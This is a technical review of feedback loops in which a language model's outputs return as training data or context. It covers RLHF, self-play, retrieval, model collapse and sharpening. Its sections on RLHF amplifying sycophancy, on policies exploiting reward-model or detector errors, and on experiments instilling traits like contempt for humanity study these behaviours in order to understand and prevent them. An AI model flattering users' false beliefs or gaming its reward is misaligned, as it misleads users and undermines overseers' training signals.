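# Self-conditioning loops in RLHF, self-play and retrieval

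## What a self-conditioning loop is

A self-conditioning loop is a process in which a model's outputs become part of its later inputs or training signal. Most of the research concerns large language models, which write text by predicting each piece from the text before it.

For example, someone asks a model when the road bridge in their town opened. The model's training data contained almost nothing about the bridge, so it guesses 1931. The person publishes that date in an article on their local-history site. A year later, someone else asks the same question. This time the model searches the web first, finds the article and answers 1931 again. The answer now has a citation, but it is still based only on the model's original guess.

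Any such loop has four parts. A generator produces outputs, a store keeps them, a selector determines which of them come back, and an update changes what the generator does next. In the bridge case, the generator is the model, the store is the website and the search engine's record of it, and the selector is the search engine's ranking. The update is only the article's presence in the text that the model reads before answering, and the model itself does not change. One pass through all four parts is called a round.

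*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes the simplest version of the loop as an algorithm. The algorithm trains a model on an original dataset, samples a batch of new text from it, uses that text in training the next model, and repeats for a fixed number of generations. The training set is the store, retraining is the update, and in the simplest case the selector accepts every sample. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate cycle of data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation and inference refinement, with automatic evaluation running alongside. Two of these stages, model optimisation and inference refinement, are updates in the sense used above. Optimisation changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while inference refinement changes only how the model arrives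 at an answer.

A loop does not necessarily make things worse. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues explain in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) that, in systems theory, positive feedback amplifies the effect of an input and negative feedback damps it, and neither term means good or bad. They prefer to ask whether the system stabilizes, and whether the state it reaches is desirable. A model that is slightly wordy in the first round could be very wordy by the fifth, equally wordy, or less wordy.

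### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 as the standard one. Developers first train the model on question-and-answer examples, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Next, the model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and an annotator marks the one they prefer. Developers then use these preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

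In the last step, the original model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

The reward model usually rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

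$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

A one-point gap means the annotator should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the labels carry no information about whether an answer is good enough. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

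Training the policy on the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has learned from a limited sample of text and its scores elsewhere are extrapolations. A policy can find answers that score well and that people do not in fact prefer, which is known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

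Here π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's answers. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model and, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

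RLHF can involve two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training updates the policy's parameters, repeatedly and with no person involved. In the outer loop, developers collect new labels on the updated policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Not everyone runs the outer loop. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preference data, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. But Lambert counts five RLHF steps in the published account of Meta's Llama 2, and he reports a working assumption among developers that the best labels are "on-policy", meaning that annotators judge text from the current family of models. With on-policy labels, each new batch covers text that the previous batch helped to shape.

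### Self-play

In self-play, a system supplies its own opponent or exercises. The idea comes from games, where a program plays both sides and training makes the winning moves more likely, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. The rules of the game determine who won, regardless of how the program evaluated the position.

Language tasks often have no such rules. In a common setup, one model acts as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which answers them. A filter called a data gate determines which tasks enter the training pool. If the answer is a program, the system can score it by running it. For answers that can't be run, one option is a self-consistency reward, equal to the share of the solver's sampled answers that agree with the given one. If the solver answers an arithmetic problem eight times and gets 42 five times, each 42 earns 5/8 whether or not it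 is correct, and an answer that appears only once earns 1/8.

The word "self" can mislead, because a system that its developers call self-improving may have a very reliable outside checker or none at all. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without ongoing human annotation, and they explicitly allow it to include teacher models, verifiers and separately trained reward models.

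### Retrieval and indexes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step places documents in the model's context, the text it reads before writing, and the model uses them to answer. *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models* (Huang and Huang, 2024) divides the basic procedure into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, software cuts the documents into passages and records how to find each one. A traditional inverted index lists, for every word, the documents that contain it. Newer systems also turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. During retrieval, the system compares the question with the index and ranks the passages, and a slower, more accurate model may reorder the top few. For generation, the system usually just joins the question to the top-ranked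 passages and passes the result to the language model.

Huang and Huang list among RAG's strengths that the retrieved information is "derived from real-world data, authored by humans". The bridge article is an exception because it is a self-authored document, meaning a document in the search pool that the answering model wrote.

Model text can also get into the index. MEMWALKER, one of the systems in their survey, splits a long text into segments and summarises them into a tree, so a search can start from the summaries. This tree is a model-generated index, as are tags, links or memory entries that a model writes and that later steer a search. The risk here, unlike that of the bridge article, is that a search may never reach a passage that is still correct, because the summary it goes by left out a detail.

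The four parts look like this in the three settings:

| Part | RLHF | Self-play | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Policy writing candidate answers | Proposer writing tasks, solver answering them | Model writing answers, articles or summaries |
| Store | Labelled comparisons | Pool of tasks and attempts | Document collection and its index |
| Selector | Annotators, then the reward model | Data gate, then a checker or a self-consistency reward | Search ranking |
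| Update | Change to the policy's parameters | Change to the parameters behind one or both roles | New text in the context, parameters unchanged |

The last row is relevant to how easily a loop can be undone. Deleting the bridge article stops the retrieval loop, unless a later model has already trained on the page. Removing a habit that training has put into the parameters takes more training.

### Closed, half-open and corrected loops

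Suppose the bridge opened in 1928. If the history site automatically publishes whatever the model writes, the loop is closed, meaning it has no outside signal, which is information that does not depend on the model's outputs. If the model instead drafts two articles, one with 1931 and one with 1934, and an editor picks one, the loop is half-open, because an outside judge selects, but only among the model's own outputs. Even an editor who knows the correct date can do no better than 1931. The loop becomes corrected when the editor can change the date to 1928, or when the town archive publishes its own page.

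Research on image generators has close equivalents. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) defines three loops. The "fully synthetic loop" is a closed loop, in which each model trains only on the previous model's samples. The "fresh data loop" is a corrected loop, which adds newly collected real data every round. The intermediate "synthetic augmentation loop" mixes the samples with the same fixed set of real data each time, so it has an outside signal that never renews. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) considers adding outside information by having a person, or a program that encodes expert knowledge, repair the model's samples before the next model trains on them.

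Running code can produce either a half-open or a corrected loop. The loop is half-open if an outside test only selects among the solver's own programs by passing or failing them. It is corrected if the system runs a program and stores the computed value as the right answer to a task, because that value may not appear in any of the solver's samples.

Control engineers use "closed loop" differently, for any system whose output feeds back into it, and so do Pagan and colleagues. By that definition, every loop described so far is closed, including the one with the archive.

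Human preference labels are the hard case because they carry information from outside the model, but only about outputs the model produced. An annotator's taste depends little, if at all, on the model. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, observe that the model's own sampling controls which outputs receive feedback. They count this as an advantage, since the model can learn from its bad answers as well as its good ones. But it also limits the feedback, because if a model never writes a two-sentence answer, no annotator can prefer one. The reward model might still give such an answer a high score by extrapolating from many comparisons in which shorter answers beat longer ones. That score would have no effect until the policy wrote a two-sentence answer, however, and the KL penalty discourages answers that the starting model hardly ever wrote.

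The problem is familiar from automated decisions about people. Pagan and colleagues describe hiring algorithms that learn only about candidates the firm hired, lenders that observe repayment only from people who got a loan, and predictive policing systems that record crime only where police patrol. The problem may be worse in RLHF in one respect, because a bank has a list of the applicants it refused, but nobody has a list of the answers a model did not write.

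Collecting the labels can also create a small loop. Lambert notes that when annotators judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, so the second comparison depends on text the model wrote earlier.

RLHF with human labels is therefore half-open. It becomes a corrected loop if annotators also write or edit answers, and a closed one if the policy supplies the labels itself. Lambert says many teams new to RLHF use feedback from another model instead of human annotators. Two models that learned from much the same text may share a bias, and the judge will then approve the errors that most need catching, even though the loop looks half-open.

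### Two senses of "self-conditioning"

In its broad sense, the term covers all of these loops, whatever they feed back, such as an error, a tone or a preference for certain sources. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly to mean that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows that usage. "Self-conditioning effect" refers to this narrower finding, and "self-conditioning loop" to the wider process.

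The effect can arise in a loop that runs within a single session, where the conversation so far is the store, the selector keeps everything, and each new turn is an update. A loop can also run without the effect. An RLHF policy can drift towards long answers without any old answers in its context, because the change is in its parameters. In the bridge loop, the model may repeat 1931 because a web page gives that date, and it might copy a human historian's error just as readily.

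*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews the wider literature on performative prediction, meaning predictions that alter the thing they predict. For example, a lender's forecast changes who gets a loan, which changes the lender's future data. The feedback in such cases is mostly other people's behaviour, whereas a self-conditioning loop feeds the model's own output back to it, sometimes word for word.

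### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what must happen under stated assumptions, even in a loop that hardly anyone runs. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), for example, calls the fully synthetic loop untypical of real applications but useful for the theory of model collapse, the severe loss of performance that can follow when models train on model output. Experiments can show cause by changing one part of a loop and keeping the rest fixed, though they often use stand-ins. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common design in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges because people are expensive. Simulations can run many rounds cheaply, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions, and Pagan and colleagues complain that the ad hoc models in fairness research are hard even to compare with one another. Observation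 of deployed systems can show that a loop occurs outside the laboratory, and on what scale. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because researchers can't compare the web with a version in which the bridge article never appeared.

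## What theory predicts about repeated feedback

Let p be the share of a model's answers that have a given trait, such as running past 300 words. Sampling noise moves p at random from one round to the next. A judge that favors long answers raises p, and a reward for the model's own confidence reinforces whatever the model already does most. Outside data can pull p back. Each of these effects has a simple mathematical model. The worked numbers are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

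### Drift

In the simplest loop, answers are not selected by preference. A developer samples n answers from the model and trains the next model on all of them, and the next model reproduces the sample's proportions exactly. If the current model gives long answers with probability p, and K of the n sampled answers are long, the next model gives long answers with probability K/n. This equals p on average, so the loop favors neither long nor short answers. But K/n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and these random changes accumulate because each round starts from the last one's result.

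The quantity to follow is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the answers are long and zero when all or none are. If p′ is the next share, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p - \Big(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,p(1-p)$$

With ten answers a round, a tenth of the remaining variety disappears each round on average, so 35% is left after ten rounds, compared with 99% when there are a thousand answers a round.

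An outcome that disappears in one round of feedback doesn't come back in later rounds. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose faces come up in exactly the proportions of those ten rolls. Any given face has a 16% chance of not appearing in the rolls, in which case the new die will never show it. All six faces appear only 27% of the time, so the new die is usually missing at least one.

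*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that this process, applied to the words in a corpus, is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to model gene variants that spread or die out by chance. Riis also gives a formula for the case where part of the corpus stays in place each round. By that formula, a ten-word corpus that regenerates only half its text each round still has 60% of its variety after ten rounds, compared with 35% if all the text is regenerated. A word missing from one new batch also survives if it is in the half that stayed.

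Drift alone does not amplify a bias in any particular direction. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a loop like the one with the die must end with a single value, and that each value's chance of being that value equals its original probability. So a trait that starts at 20% takes over in one run out of five and vanishes in the other four.

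Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint of the same work. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare outputs, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. They give three causes: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and flaws in the training procedure. The die collapses from finite samples alone. The group also proves that when a bell curve is refitted each round to a fixed number of samples, its spread shrinks to zero and its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit.

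*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original corpus, and that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples loses its spread after about as many rounds as there are samples per round. In a corpus of billions of words, anything common would survive drift alone for far more rounds than anyone is likely to run, but rare things can disappear much sooner. Riis ran the loop for ten rounds on a model that predicts each word from the previous two, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. As rare word sequences dropped out, the model fell back on shorter contexts, and its text became more generic.

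Real networks do not reproduce the proportions in their training data perfectly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that trained networks behave like pure Wright–Fisher drift plus a bias with a measurable size and direction. A feedback loop may therefore contain some selection even when no judge prefers one output over another.

### Replacing or accumulating data

The die loop throws away the old rolls each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, work out what happens when the old data stay. Their model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real examples. It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh random noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. If E₁ is the first model's error on real data, the error in round t is

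$$E_t^{\text{replace}} = t\,E_1 \qquad\qquad E_t^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

If each batch of labels replaces the last, every round adds the same amount to the squared error. If the batches accumulate instead, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise has weight 1/i and adds 1/i² times E₁, the squared error after the first round. The sum of the 1/i² terms never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times E₁ with replacement and 1.55 times E₁ with accumulation.

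The extra data account for only part of this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a training set that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. With that set, the error in round ten is 2.93 times E₁ and keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

They found a similar split in small language models trained on children's stories. Test loss rose when each round's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the result is about keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. In their image models, accumulating data slowed the damage but didn't stop it.

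Other theorists are more pessimistic. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that collapse is unavoidable in their statistical model when training uses only synthetic data, and estimate how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before collapse occurs. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) replies that a lasting share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary, because error stays bounded in an accumulating pool even as the real share falls towards zero.

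Much of this dispute is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it in their theorem to mean error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* instead compares a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data. If a loop's error levels off at 1.64 times its starting value, the model has not collapsed by the first definition, but it is worse than the model the loop started from.

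### Selection by a fixed preference

Now suppose a judge prefers long answers equally strongly in every round. The natural scale is odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of long answers. If each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, a share of 20% becomes about 65% after five rounds and 94% after ten. Rare traits take longer to become noticeable. One that starts at 1% reaches only 7% after five rounds and 37% after ten.

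A favoured trait can still disappear by chance if the sample is small. If each model trains on 100 answers, a favoured trait that starts at 1% has a 22% chance of being lost in the first round.

RLHF produces this kind of multiplication. The penalised objective given earlier, with reward r, penalty weight β and starting model π_ref, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

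Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If every long answer scores Δ more than every short one, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e^{Δ/β}. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.04 points is enough to raise the odds by a factor of 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators with a preference that small choose the long answer 51% of the time. Detecting it with ordinary statistical confidence would take nearly 10,000 comparisons.

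A single RLHF run applies this tilt once, no matter how long the run lasts. The starting model and the reward in the formula stay fixed during the run, so further training only brings the policy closer to the same solution.

If developers then start a second run with the new policy as its reference, the tilt applies again to a distribution that has already shifted. After k such runs, the weight on each answer is e^{kr/β}, the same as after one run with the penalty divided by k. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy can move in each run, but not its total movement over many runs. For example, five runs at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.02.

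The effect is less predictable when the reward is updated but the original reference policy is kept. If annotators judge the new policy's answers and still prefer long ones by the same 0.04 points, the optimal policy does not change. If the gap widens as long answers become more common, the optimal policy shifts further toward them. This might happen if the policy supplies its own labels and rates familiar answers more highly.

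Users can apply the same kind of pressure without a reward model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a loop in which people pick their favourites among a model's samples and the next model trains only on the picks. The expected reward rises each round and its variance falls to zero, so eventually every output scores at or near the maximum. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers curators whose preferences differ from those of the model's users. If the curators' exponentiated reward has a positive covariance with the users', the users still gain. Otherwise the users' reward may oscillate and never reach its maximum.

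Riis examines a selector that looks a few words ahead and admits text to the corpus only if it continues acceptably. If "acceptable" just means typical of the existing corpus, the loop ends with a corpus that has lost the long-range structure that made looking ahead useful. But if the rule requires structure that a short-context model can't produce, that structure persists. A test or a proof checker could supply such a rule for code or mathematics. For ordinary prose, Riis warns that selection may only reinforce the tastes editors and readers already have.

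### When RLHF increases sycophancy

Answers that share a trait do not all score the same, so a single gap Δ is a simplification. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact condition for sycophancy, a trait that matters a good deal in practice. They define it as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

For a given prompt, let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^{r/β} over its agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, and Z the average over all of them. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of the penalty weight; the formulas here keep the earlier meaning.) After RLHF, the chance of agreeing changes by

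$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

This is the covariance, under the starting model, between agreeing and e^{r/β}, divided by Z. The odds of agreement are multiplied by m₁/m₀, so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The p(1 − p) term means a model that almost never agrees with a mistake will barely change, even if the reward is badly biased.

When the penalty is strong, the policy can't move far, and whether agreement rises or falls depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually warm and well written, scores 4. Correcting answers have the higher average, and at β = 5 RLHF reduces agreement from 50% to 48%.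 At β = 1, the rare high-scoring answers get enough weight to raise agreement from 50% to 70%.

Repeated runs first lower agreement and then raise it. If each run at β = 5 uses the policy from the previous run as its reference, agreement falls from 50% to 48%, stays there for a second run, and then climbs to 52%, 60% and 70% over the next three. A developer who stopped measuring after the second run would conclude that the training reduces sycophancy.

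The reward gap comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues show that if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the sign of the average gap depends on the average log-odds that agreeing answers beat correcting ones. This average can favor correcting answers even when agreeing answers win more often. Suppose agreeing answers beat 90% of correcting answers 60% of the time, but lose to the other 10%, which are excellent, 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

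The researchers measured how common this gap is by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, collecting 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The model that wrote these answers was instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions. But the gaps did predict behaviour when the researchers sampled N ordinary answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the rest.

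A remedy follows from the same mathematics. Subtracting β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer, whenever that number is positive, returns agreement to exactly its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that prevents an increase, measured by KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy trained against a noisy one may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

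### Selection by the model's own confidence

A self-rewarding loop needs no annotators. In the version that theorists study most, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, and each round's reference is the current model. The RLHF solution then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

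Each round raises the distribution to a power greater than one, which researchers call sharpening. With only two possible answers, each round multiplies the log-odds between them by that power. If the power is 1.5 (β = 2), an answer that starts at 55% reaches 82% after five rounds and 99% after eight.

A fixed preference for long answers makes them more common from any starting point, whereas sharpening makes them more common only if they are already the majority. If exactly half the answers are long, sharpening changes nothing in theory, but the slightest sampling noise breaks the tie. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that majority-vote rewards, which are given to answers that match the model's most common one, have a similar tipping point at one half. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) studies how noise near a tie affects which answer becomes dominant.

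The result again depends on which parts of the loop the developers renew. If the reward follows the current model but the reference stays at the original one, then at β = 2 the 55% answer rises to 60% and stops. It keeps rising only if β is 1 or less. Majority-vote rewards show the same contrast. *SIMIT* (2026) finds no change after the first exact update, while in *PowerFlow* (2026), where the reference is renewed, the model converges on the answer that was initially most likely.

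The two-answer case leaves out the fact that a language model assigns probability to exact texts, and a correct answer may have many wordings. Suppose six wordings of the right answer have 10% each, and one wording of a wrong answer has 40%. The model is right 60% of the time at first, 43% after one round of sharpening at power 1.5, and 21% after two. Sharpening favours the most probable text, so an error that is always phrased the same way can become more likely than a correct answer whose probability is split among several wordings.

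Against this background, the guarantees in Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, look surprisingly optimistic. They study this same log-probability reward with a renewed reference, and prove that the influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Their theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n pairs of sampled answers a round and T rounds, that share is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

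$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

κ₀ measures the quality of the initial model. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the top answer's probability, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers has a κ₀ of 100. With 10,000 pairs a round and c = 0.1, the term containing κ₀ shrinks by a factor of nearly six each round.

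The proof assumes that the family of models contains the exact solution of each update. It also assumes that, in every round and on every prompt, the top answer has probability at least c and leads the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ. The theorem also restricts the regularisation parameter to a range that depends on n. In exact sharpening, the top answer's probability and lead never shrink, so the two conditions on the top answer hold in every round if they hold for the initial model. With finite samples, they have to hold throughout the run.

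But "top answer" means the answer the final model itself rates highest, and the theorem doesn't require it to be correct. A model that gives a wrong date 90% of the time on every prompt has a κ₀ of 1.1, which is close to the ideal value of 1. The effect of starting out undecided fades, but the effect of the initial ranking of answers doesn't, and in exact sharpening that ranking alone determines the outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't support Fu and colleagues' description of the process as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases. They treat nearly all the probability ending up on one answer as success, but it would be collapse under any definition based on variety.

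Sharpening improves accuracy when a model's most probable answer is right more often than an answer sampled at random from the model. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model always gives one of them a probability of 55%. If that more probable answer is right on 70% of questions, sharpening raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 52% to 70%. If it is right on only 40% of questions, accuracy falls from 49% to 40%. In both cases, the final accuracy is what the model would have had before sharpening if someone had always taken its most probable answer.

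*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise says that convergence reinforces good solutions where confidence matches correctness and amplifies errors where it does not. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) adds a requirement about coverage, which is the probability that the initial model already gives to high-quality responses. Its lower bounds show that finding those responses takes more samples when coverage is poor. A model's most probable response is hard to find when the text is long, so training can still help by making a good answer take less computation to produce. But it can't supply a fact that the model ranks below a mistake.

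### Outside data

Suppose now that a fixed fraction L of every round's training data comes from outside, and the rest from the current model. Let x be the difference between the model's share of long answers and the share in the outside data. If selection adds b to the model's share each round, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-L)(x_t + b), \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad x^* = \frac{(1-L)\,b}{L}$$

With a push of two percentage points a round (b = 0.02) and 10% outside data, the offset settles at 18 points, nine times the push. With 50% outside data, it settles at 2 points. With only 1%, the formula gives 198 points, which is impossible for a share. Instead, nearly every answer would become long, and the push would weaken as fewer short answers remained to convert.

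More outside data also makes the loop settle faster. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the steady offset by 1 − L, where L is the share of data from outside. With half the data from outside, the loop covers 97% of the distance in five rounds. With 10%, it covers 65% in ten rounds, so an offset of 12 points at that stage would still be growing.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves the case with no push. If the outside data follow a fixed distribution and the training set is large enough to ignore sampling noise, the model's distance from that distribution is multiplied by 1 − L each round. With no outside data, the model doesn't move, which agrees with the drift model, where the average share stays constant. The model still converges if the outside fraction declines over time, provided that the fractions sum to infinity. This last result is fragile, because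 with any steady push the offset grows as L gets smaller.

Hardt also finds that keeping old data slows recovery. Suppose every round adds equal amounts of real and generated text, and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions. If each round uses only new data, a bias in the initial model falls to a tenth of its size within four rounds. If the pool keeps everything, the same drop takes about 125 rounds. This result and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' both arise because a large pool of old data dilutes new noise and new corrections equally.

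Accumulation also doesn't limit the drift from a consistent bias. Suppose a pool starts with one batch of real text, and each round adds an equal-sized batch from the model, shifted by b = 0.02. The pool's offset is 4 points after ten rounds and 8 after a hundred. If each new batch replaced the old data, the offset would be 20 points after ten rounds. Accumulation makes the offset grow far more slowly, but it keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The π²/6 bound applies to random noise, which averages out in a pool, unlike a consistent bias.

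These calculations are special cases of performative prediction. As Hardt recounts, the standard results in that field guarantee that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is small compared with the curvature of its loss, meaning roughly how sharply errors are penalised. Hardt asks what happens when the influence is large. In the paper's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which then get watched longer. Average watch time is a·q + k·f, where q is the video's quality, f is the platform's current prediction, and a and k are their weights. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

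$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,q + k\,f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad f^* = \frac{a}{1+\delta-k}\,q \quad\text{if } |k| < 1+\delta$$

With a = 0.1 and k = 0.9, promotion accounts for 90% of the outcome, but the predictions still settle on q without any penalty. Each new prediction is nine-tenths the previous prediction and one-tenth q, so the error shrinks by a tenth each round. If k is 1.2, the predictions grow without bound unless the penalty δ exceeds 0.2. With δ = 1, they settle at an eighth of q, which is the wrong value but still ranks the videos correctly. Hardt calls q a stable signal and argues that retraining finds its direction, though not its scale, even when the model's own influence is far stronger.

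This result is encouraging for loops in which something true enters every round, but it depends on q being the only input that enters every round. Suppose watch time also includes a constant 0.02 for videos with bright thumbnails, whatever the model predicts. With a = 0.1, k = 0.9 and no penalty, predictions for those videos end up 0.2 too high, ten times the original bias. Retraining can't separate quality from an equally steady influence. In RLHF, annotators' preference for length or agreement could be just as stable as their preference for correct answers, and the loop would then settle on a mixture of these preferences.

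### What the models leave out

All of these derivations follow one trait on one prompt, or treat prompts as separate. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the effect of errors depends on whether they push those parameters the same way across prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested this on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the expected direction of training stayed the same. When they reversed the same fraction by a shared rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the errors pushed the parameters in a similar direction across prompts. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to b, because a judge that is wrong 30% of the time in unrelated ways may do less harm than one that is wrong 5% of the time in favour of the same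 habit.

Treating b as constant is another simplification. Once every answer is long, annotators may tire of long answers, and the push would fade, or they may just as well come to expect them.

The theoretical models also include only one generative model, whereas developers often train on text from other companies' systems. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this. Text from a second model counts as an outside signal for the first only if the second has not learned from the first. If both train on the same web for several rounds, part of what each developer counts as L is text from its own model that has passed through the other.

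Nearly everything above assumes retraining. In a conversation, or in the bridge example, the parameters stay fixed and the model's own text is only fed back to it as input. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly processes its own last output under the same prompt, and notes that nothing in such a chain prevents the variety of its sentences from increasing. The shrinking factor 1 − 1/n doesn't apply to these loops, because it comes from fitting a new model to a finite sample.

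## Experiments on retraining and repeated RLHF

In theory, a trait drifts at random in a loop that only copies, and moves in one direction in a loop that applies a steady preference. Experimenters can test the copying case by giving a model an obvious trait, training a fresh model on its outputs, and repeating the process.

### Retraining without a reward

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Some of the traits are dangerous, such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a habit of giving harmful advice. Others are just easy to spot, such as "bliss", a gushing, mystical tone, and "lucky", a superstitious optimism.

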